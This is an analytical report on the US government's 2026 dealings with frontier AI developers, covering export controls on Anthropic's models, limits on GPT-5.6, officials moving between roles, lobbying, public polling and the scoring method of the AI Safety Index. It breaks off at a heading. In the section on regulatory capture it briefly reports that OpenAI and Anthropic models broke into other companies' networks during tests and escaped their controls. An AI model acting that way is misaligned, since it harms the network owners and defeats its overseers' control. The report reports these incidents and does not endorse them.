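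The letter that ended the suspension supports this reading. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including "deemed" exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). When someone in the United States gives a foreign national access to controlled technology, the law deems it an export to that person's home country, so an export rule could apply to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

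It is unclear whether the law extends that far. The power Just Security describes covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and finding software flaws is not obviously one of them. The suspension ended after 18 days without a court ruling on the question.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).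 The Commerce Department therefore kept power over Anthropic's later releases, although no AI law had given it that power.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work beside its evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This support should improve the tests, but it also makes the evaluators more reliant on the company they are evaluating.

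According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to be taken offline. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day and gave the government the participants' names. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" but thought cooperating was the quickest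 way to a broad release.

That release came on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acted | The Commerce Department | The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy |
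| Form | An order | A request |
| Legal basis | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | None needed |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Immediate effect | Nobody could use either model | A small group of partners could use it |
| End | 30 June, on conditions that also cover future models | 9 July, after changes to the model or its release |

Just Security noted speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, since it suggests that officials were worried about powerful cyber models in general. Officials still treated OpenAI more gently, asking it for a delay but ordering Anthropic to carry out a recall. One innocent explanation is that GPT-5.6 was not yet public, so there was nothing to recall. But officials could have asked Anthropic for a recall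 before ordering one.

These events are in tension with the administration's formal policy. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements for AI models. Ten days later, Commerce used a different law to impose what was in effect a licence requirement. By the time the White House approached OpenAI, the company had seen what could happen to a developer the government was unhappy with, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

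The government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what would count as a failed test, or whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute, unlike this voluntary and unpublished framework.

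### People who move between government and developers

A former official can bring a company expertise, contacts or a reassuring name, but some of these jobs carry far more authority than others.

| Person | Government background | Role at the developer | What the role can decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Nakasone | Led the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024 | OpenAI director since June 2024, on its Safety and Security Committee | With the rest of the committee, can halt a release |
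| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic director since February 2026 | One vote on a board that can stop a release or dismiss the chief executive |
| Richard Fontaine | State Department, National Security Council and Senate staff | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | With the other trustees, elects directors and approves certain risk reports |
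| Ben Bernanke | Chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | Trustee | The same |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court justice, and posts under three presidents | Trustee from January to August 2026, then Chief Global Affairs Officer | Now manages relations with governments, with no stated power over releases |

Nakasone has the most direct authority over a model. He also spent years running two of the agencies most interested in what such models can do. One of them, Cyber Command, later became an OpenAI customer, but no public evidence connects him to that agreement. His background would help him judge a model with Astra's hacking skills, and few other directors at any developer have similar experience.

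Cuéllar's move is more awkward. As a trustee, he helped choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's executives, and he now reports to one of those executives, president Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's announcement that he had left the trust to join the company did not mention a waiting period between the two jobs. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee. But if trustees can expect well-paid jobs at the company, they have a reason not to annoy its leaders. The rule against trustees holding a financial stake was meant to prevent that incentive.

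Cuéllar also shows how few people work on both sides of AI policy. Dastin notes in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that a 2025 study Cuéllar co-led informed California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and must now follow. Cuéllar worked in Barack Obama's White House, and his job now is to find common ground with the Trump White House.

Some people have taken government roles without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief. They serve part-time as technology advisers and do not award contracts. The Army said they would stay out of matters that could benefit their employers,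 but an adviser who recommends more use of AI helps the whole industry, including his own company.

Elon Musk led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, known as DOGE, from January to May 2025 while still running xAI and SpaceX. He could influence which agencies shrank and which systems they used, including agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them. No other developer's chief executive has held a comparable government position.

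### Lobbying and political money

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta's total also covers social media issues such as children's safety and privacy, so it is a poor measure of how hard Meta lobbies on AI. Anthropic's increase from less than $1 million in 2024 is more informative.

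Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025, according to Federal Election Commission filings. The couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. These were personal gifts, and OpenAI did not fund either group. That distinction may matter less in practice than in law, because OpenAI depends on the administration's goodwill.

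In February 2026, the month of its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic announced the gift itself, though such groups generally don't have to name their donors. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, which focus on state elections. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly in support of Trump, but he owns several businesses, so it would be misleading to count the sum as AI lobbying.

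Developers also help write the rules. Anthropic says it worked closely with several federal departments for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the June executive order. Others also influenced the order. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

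At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg called the pledge a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

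The commitment can be read as successful lobbying for self-regulation, since Trump still opposed federal legislation and the companies took on no new legal duties. That reading fits some signatories better than others. Anthropic had endorsed a binding state law and funded candidates who want more such laws, yet it signed the same document as companies whose leaders had paid to defeat such candidates. Taking part in a White House event is therefore weak evidence of which laws a company wants.

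### Ties to other states

The American developers also have agreements with foreign governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in 2025, covering subjects such as public services and security research. The memoranda are voluntary and leave purchases to later contracts. Two British politicians have also taken jobs with developers. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic in October 2025, and in December OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former chancellor, to run its programme of government partnerships.

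Gulf investment also ties some developers to foreign governments. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. These investors can't choose the boards, but a government that supplies capital, land and electricity could pressure a developer by withholding further support. There is no public evidence that one has done so.

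Mistral's closest ties are to France. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. France's public investment bank is a shareholder in Mistral, which has also worked since 2025 with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software. The French government presents the agreement as a way to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The suspension of Fable 5 strengthened that argument, and Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Relying on Mistral protects the French military from a US cutoff, but Mistral may find it harder to refuse a request from the French government than from any other customer.

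The US government has accused three Chinese developers of helping China's military. The strength of the evidence varies:

- **Z.ai.** In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it. Commerce said that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis.
- **DeepSeek.** In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official was anonymous, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.
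- **Alibaba.** In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military against targets in the United States. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them false. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a list of Chinese military companies that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba denied being a military company or taking part in any programme to share civilian technology with the armed forces.

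The Commerce Department's listing of Z.ai is a formal decision, so it deserves more weight than a leaked memo or an anonymous briefing. But the department did not publish its evidence, and the finding that Anthropic endangered national security shows that an official label can rest on disputed reasoning. The denials are also weak evidence, because a Chinese company could hardly confirm secret work for the military, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work when asked.

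## Do government ties make a developer less independent?

The answer depends on whom a developer should be independent of and what it should be free to do. In June 2026 Anthropic was suing the Pentagon while obeying the Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign users from two of its models. It could refuse the Pentagon's terms and criticise officials in public, but it could not keep its own products on the market. Other freedoms probably matter more for safety, such as the freedom to hold back a model that officials are eager to use, or to admit that a model already in military service is less reliable than its users think.

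### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors have long had a similar problem, because investors rely on their opinion of a company that pays them. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (ACCA, 2026) contains the international standards on auditor independence, which distinguish two kinds. Independence of mind, which American auditors call independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable, informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had suffered.

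The outsider in this test has to be informed. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), the rulebook of a British accountants' body, also uses the "reasonable and informed third party test". So neither suspicion based on a misleading headline nor public trust shows whether an auditor is independent.

The comparison with auditors is imperfect because an auditor sells an independent opinion, whereas a developer sells a model, and nobody expects the developer to be neutral about its own product. The comparison works best when the developer acts as a judge, such as when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or tells the government which dangers to expect.

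A government tie can make a developer look less independent without affecting any of its decisions. For example, nobody has linked OpenAI director Paul Nakasone to the company's contract with Cyber Command, which he once led. But when Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to address a real or perceived conflict of interest, it did not reply. Disclosure is an easy remedy for this kind of problem. If OpenAI had shown that Nakasone stayed out of the deal, a reasonable outsider would probably have been satisfied.

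A developer that looks independent can still be subject to government restrictions. Anthropic looked very independent in the spring of 2026, when it was fighting the Pentagon in court. By July, the Commerce Department had reserved the right to restrict two of its models again, a power it has whether or not Anthropic sells anything to the government.

### How much money is at stake?

Revenue is the most obvious way for a customer to influence a supplier. Each of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements is capped at $200 million. Over two years, the current length of OpenAI's agreement, that averages at most $100 million a year. The table compares this with what three of the companies earn.

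| Company | Revenue | $100 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | About $400 billion in 2025 | 0.025% |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | About $9 billion a year | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | More than $65 billion a year | 0.15% |

Anthropic's revenue figures come from *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings. They are run rates, which project a recent period over a full year and are less reliable than audited annual revenue. According to the newsletter, Anthropic may also count some sales through cloud companies at full value, while its competitors count only their own share. Even if that greatly inflated the figures, the Pentagon's share would still be small. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora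 (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, so a full $100 million from the Pentagon would have covered less than 1.3% of it.

A rough benchmark for these percentages comes from auditing, where the international code calls for special safeguards when one client of public importance, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. None of the three companies comes close to that share, and on the latest public record the Pentagon had committed about a hundredth of the ceilings.

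xAI is harder to place. A payment of $100 million would be 5% of revenue for a company earning $2 billion a year, and xAI's AI business may have been smaller than that when it signed in July 2025. Now that it belongs to SpaceX, its own agreement matters less than its parent's much larger government business in rockets and satellites.

These shares understate the influence of money for two reasons. A company may care more about the contracts it hopes to win than about those it has, and its government sales team may depend entirely on public customers even if the company as a whole does not. Still, it's hard to believe that any of the three companies in the table would hide a serious danger to protect 1% of its revenue.

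### Why a small share does not settle the matter

A government can hurt a developer far more by using its legal powers than by cancelling a contract. Anthropic predicted in court that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue, at least a thousand times the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon had committed to it.

The damage could also have spread through Anthropic's suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and does business with the military. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced Nvidia to choose between them. Anthropic can replace a government customer much more easily than its supply of chips.

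Customers also had reason to worry. In May the design software company Figma warned investors that the dispute might harm its sales to federal agencies, because it had built AI features for them on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A company choosing a model for its products might reasonably prefer a developer that gets on well with the administration, even if it agrees with Anthropic about weapons.

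After the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) drew investors' attention to the government's power to shut the company down. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, Business Standard, 2026). Lawyers put every plausible danger into a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic has changed its behaviour, but it does show that the company considered the risk important enough to tell investors about.

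Fear of retaliation can also influence companies that the government has never punished. When OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, it may have shared the White House's concerns, feared being treated as Anthropic was, or both, and outsiders can't tell which. Independence in fact is hard to judge mainly because government pressure leaves little evidence unless a company resists and the dispute goes to court.

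Having no government contracts gives a developer little protection from this kind of pressure. The Commerce Department could have sent its June order to a company that had never sold the government anything. Close ties didn't make Anthropic compliant either. It was the company that refused the Pentagon's terms, even though the military relied on Claude more than on any other model for classified work. One case can't establish a rule, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if contracts made developers obedient. Being hard to replace may even have made Anthropic more willing to refuse.

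### Secrets, careers and a customer that is also an overseer

Access to secret information can shape a developer's judgement in less visible ways. According to the contracts that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon could brief all four companies on its missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The wording suggests that the Pentagon expected its briefings to influence which models the companies built and released. They could make a developer more careful, for example by showing how a hostile state would misuse a model, or persuade it that delay is dangerous because an adversary is catching up. In either case, the developer could not publish the evidence, so outsiders would have to take its reasoning on trust.

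Secrecy also gives the government some control over individual employees. Those who work on classified projects need a security clearance, which the government can withdraw, and they may be unable to explain an objection to colleagues who lack one.

An executive at a developer who hopes for a government post has a reason not to offend officials, and an official who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason to treat the industry leniently. Several people have moved between developers and government, but nobody has shown that the prospect of a job changed a safety decision.

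The government's two roles can also undermine its own independence, because an agency that relies on a model has something to lose if another agency finds the model unsafe. After its slow move away from Claude, the Pentagon would presumably be reluctant to replace ChatGPT or Grok soon afterwards, even if a test result was worrying.

This suggests that contracts are more likely to make the government lenient toward developers than to make developers obey it. The contracts are a minor source of income for most of the developers, but the military has come to depend on their models. The government's power over developers comes mainly from its ability to restrict and exclude them, which it has whether or not it buys anything from them.

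### The case for government influence

Government work could make a developer more trustworthy. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, giving it far more attention than most private customers give a supplier. Military users also work under unusual conditions and may find faults that ordinary users would miss.

Developers also need expertise to protect their models from state hackers. Intelligence agencies know more than almost anyone else about how such hackers work, and some of what they know is classified. A developer that avoided working with these agencies would have to protect its models with less information.

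The most important argument is that a developer free of government influence may be accountable only to its owners. Voters can't remove Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk the way they can remove a government. On this view, a company that sets its own limits on a weapon or surveillance system is making a decision that belongs to the public, even if the limits are sensible.

Many Americans seem to accept part of this argument. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the companies, and 35% were unsure. For some people, public money strengthens the case. In a survey described in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and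 Military Use* (2026), one respondent argued that Anthropic had accepted $200 million and could not then tell the government how to use the technology. This argument doesn't depend on how much of that sum the Pentagon had committed.

Most of these benefits don't require the government to be a customer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models under agreements that involve no purchase, and officials could also brief developers on foreign hackers without buying anything. A security clearance shows that a company can keep secrets, but doesn't show that its model is safe for the public.

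The accountability argument is harder to dismiss, but it supports public rules better than private contracts. Voters can't hold a government responsible for contract terms that neither they nor their representatives have seen. A public law would also apply to developers that sell nothing to the government.

### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on companies for expertise may gradually adopt the companies' view of which problems matter.

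The prototype agreements create some of the conditions for this by giving the companies an advisory role. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees a conflict of interest when companies forecast their own risks. She told The Intercept that letting AI companies decide which risks count when lives are at stake is a "subversion of democratic processes". She also doubts that they are competent to design safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

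A company whose model has escaped its controls has shown that those controls were poor, but it has also learned something useful about how they fail. The Pentagon should ask the company what it learned, without treating the answer as an independent assessment.

Khlaaf counts an arms race and speculative "existential" dangers among the risks that companies emphasise for their own benefit. She is more convincing about the arms race, because it is a good reason to buy quickly from American suppliers. Warnings of extinction are a less obvious way to attract business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic repeated them when it was trying to sell shares, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is only weak evidence that the company is sincere, because investors are more likely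 to sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out than over one it exaggerates.

A better test would be whether the forecasts include everyday failures that would give a commander a reason to use the product less, such as misidentifying a target or inventing a source in an intelligence report. The forecasts are not public, so outsiders cannot apply this test.

Khlaaf's alternative is independent assessment, which is right in principle but hard to arrange. The only testers of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI described as fully independent were government institutes, and those governments have their own interests in AI. The American institute is in the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, which gives it some distance from the military customer. But both departments answer to the same president. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said that company leaders had signed a "constitution" to police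 themselves, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

The accountability and capture arguments can both be right because they concern different parties. A contract may bring a developer under closer public control in one respect while giving the officials who use its model a reason to overlook its faults.

### What people say about trust and military use

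Polls can measure only how independent a developer appears. Most respondents also lack the knowledge that the auditors' test requires. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult survey taken the day before Amodei's public refusal. In that survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

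Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, cover trust. An earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, covers specific military uses. The table gives the main questions and results, with the pollsters' exact words in quotation marks.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
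| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 US adults | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% have little or none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% have not so much or none |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | 1,690 US adults | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
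| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 US adults | Whether companies have a responsibility to limit uses of their products, even if the government disagrees | 67% say yes |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company objects to certain military uses | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military decides 17% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 US adults | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | Support 36%, oppose 51% |
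| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 US adults | The same question about "surveillance for security purposes" | Support 45%, oppose 44% |

The sample size for the Pew survey comes from The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

The first two rows measure different things, since Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders. People often think worse of executives than of the products they use, so the difference between the rows is not good evidence that trust fell after OpenAI's deal. Pew's own trend is more informative. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and February 2026, although four developers signed Pentagon agreements in between. Distrust rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans, and these changes roughly cancelled out. The change of president is a more likely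 cause than contracts that few people had heard of.

Views of the dispute itself also differed by party. Change Research described Anthropic's rules as a way to prevent misuse, and said Hegseth believed AI companies have a duty to support national defence "without conditions". Given this wording, 47% of voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats preferred Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans preferred Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The wording was rather unfair to the Pentagon, which had asked for any lawful use, and naming Hegseth probably encouraged people to answer by party.

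Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a narrower question that Data for Progress put to 1,251 likely voters in early March. Of those surveyed, 53% thought the government should not be able to compel companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, and the word "unrestricted" makes the idea easier to oppose, so it is notable that the majority was this small.

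The evidence suggests that opposition to military work and doubt about a developer's safety claims don't always go together. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal matters to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, people who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, so were people who saw greater risks in AI. They suggest that some people may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary.

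The American polls also suggest that many people can support a company's right to refuse military work without trusting it to assess its own product, although the polls used different samples and questions. In March, more voters sided with Anthropic than with Hegseth over military limits. In June, while the government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in force, twice as many people trusted the government as trusted Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, though more than half of respondents gave no preference.

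Military ties may also be less reassuring than they used to be. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 41% in 2026 (Seck, 2026, *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*). This might make a Pentagon contract worse for a developer's image, but the poll wasn't about AI companies.

### What users and staff did

Users reacted quickly to OpenAI's deal. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* collected estimates from several data companies. On 1 March, US downloads of Claude rose 69% from the previous day to about 186,000, while ChatGPT's rose about 4% to 312,000. That weekend, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store, up from 131st on 30 January.

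The most quoted figure is a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls. Cyber Daily's *Uninstalls of OpenAI's ChatGPT increase 295%* (2026) compares this with a usual daily change of 9%, so the rise was clearly abnormal. But without the number of uninstalls, nobody can tell whether a large or tiny share of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users uninstalled it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reports a 775% rise in one-star reviews of ChatGPT, a figure with the same weakness.

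Digiday also cites a measure of how positively people discussed each company online. Between late February and early March, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3, so most of the widening gap came from OpenAI's decline. Anthropic was still ahead in May on a different measure, the company reputation ranking that Axios (2026) published with the Harris Poll, which placed it 15th and OpenAI 68th. OpenAI's score in that poll was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with one point in 2024. Anthropic's partisan gap was only one point, which is surprising for a company that had just fought a Republican administration.

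OpenAI had other problems at the time of the Pentagon deal. ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot app market had already fallen from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Digiday's figures. DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* lists other complaints, including adverts in ChatGPT, competition from Gemini and Greg Brockman's donation to a pro-Trump group. Anthropic had also been promoting Claude as ad-free. The sudden jump after the deal is hard to explain without it, but the longer decline had other causes.

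Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause that same week, but people still downloaded Claude in record numbers. They were probably rewarding a refusal they could see and understand rather than a better safety framework. Looking independent of the government was good marketing, which is a reason not to treat a public refusal as proof of selflessness.

Staff knew more than most users and had more to lose by objecting. Fortune reported that employees at rival developers signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. The day Amodei refused, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would seek the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He may have wanted those limits anyway, but he clearly thought his employees cared about them. In March, OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal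 autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

Google joined the Pentagon's classified networks even though its workers had asked for limits on Gemini. Employees seem to have less influence over Google's military work than they did in 2018, although the terms of the classified agreement are secret and may include limits they asked for.

Kalinowski's resignation and the letters were about how the military might use AI, so they are weak evidence that staff distrusted their companies' test results or safety frameworks. Someone could think OpenAI's tests were excellent and still resign over surveillance.

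No published study seems to isolate the effect of a government contract on trust in a developer's safety claims. The polls did not compare otherwise identical companies with and without contracts, and the download figures reflect both the deal and everything else that happened that week. Researchers could isolate the effect with a simple experiment in which they show people the same safety report from a fictional developer, tell a randomly chosen half that the company supplies the military, and ask everyone whether they believe the report. A second version could mention government testing instead of a sale, to find out whether people object to government involvement in general or only to military customers.

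## How do existing scorecards rank the companies?

A scorecard rates companies on a fixed list of indicators. The two most detailed scorecards for frontier developers come from the Future of Life Institute, which grades overall safety practices, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores only the companies' written safety frameworks. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The scorecards differ on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mainly because they measure different things.

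### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) came out in July and was still the latest edition in early December 2026. It is the fourth since November 2024. The institute publishes two editions a year and released one in December 2025, so the next may come soon.

The institute picked nine companies, mostly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard called Arena on 11 April. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was new to the list, and the institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of its continued investment in research, although it had no model near the top of the leaderboard at that point.

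Staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public material such as model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The institute also gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they could judge the Chinese companies in context.

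The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five come from the December edition, and the two new ones concern major safety incidents and military use of AI.

Seven reviewers, whom the Future of Life Institute describes as volunteers, did the grading. Six are academics, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer grades only the domains close to their expertise and gives each company one letter per domain. The grades are supposed to reflect absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can focus mostly on company structure and another on whistleblowing. It publishes the averages but keeps individual grades confidential.

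The last column of the table shows how much one indicator would count towards the overall score if reviewers weighted every indicator in its domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Weight of one indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, user privacy, military use | 1.9% |
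| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies and treats risks | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, positions on AI laws | 1.7% |

Company structure would therefore count for more than twice as much as military use, simply because it shares its domain with fewer indicators.

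### From letters to a score

Each letter grade is converted to a number, from 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A- and 3.3 for a B+ down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. For example, if three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) for governance, its governance score is 2.43.

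The institute rounds scores down when converting them back to letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, earns a C+ (2.3) because it is below the 2.7 required for a B-.

The same rule explains OpenAI's lower grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), just above the cutoff for a C+. In July its score fell just below the cutoff, to 2.28, and its grade dropped to a C. The scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give the new grade as C, although one sentence in the institute's full report gives it as C+.

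The 0.03 fall in OpenAI's overall score equals a total fall of about 0.18 across the six domains, which is less than the gap between a C+ and a C in one domain. Between the Future of Life Institute's December scorecard and its July successor, OpenAI fell in Risk Assessment (B to C+), Governance and Accountability (C+ to C) and Information Sharing (B to B-), but rose in Current Harms (C- to C) and Existential Safety (D to D+). Robert Trager of Oxford University also joined the panel between the editions, and Current Harms gained its two new indicators. The lower overall grade is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

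Overall scores recalculated from the published domain letters will be too low, because those letters are also rounded down. OpenAI's six letters, for example, average 2.10.

### The results

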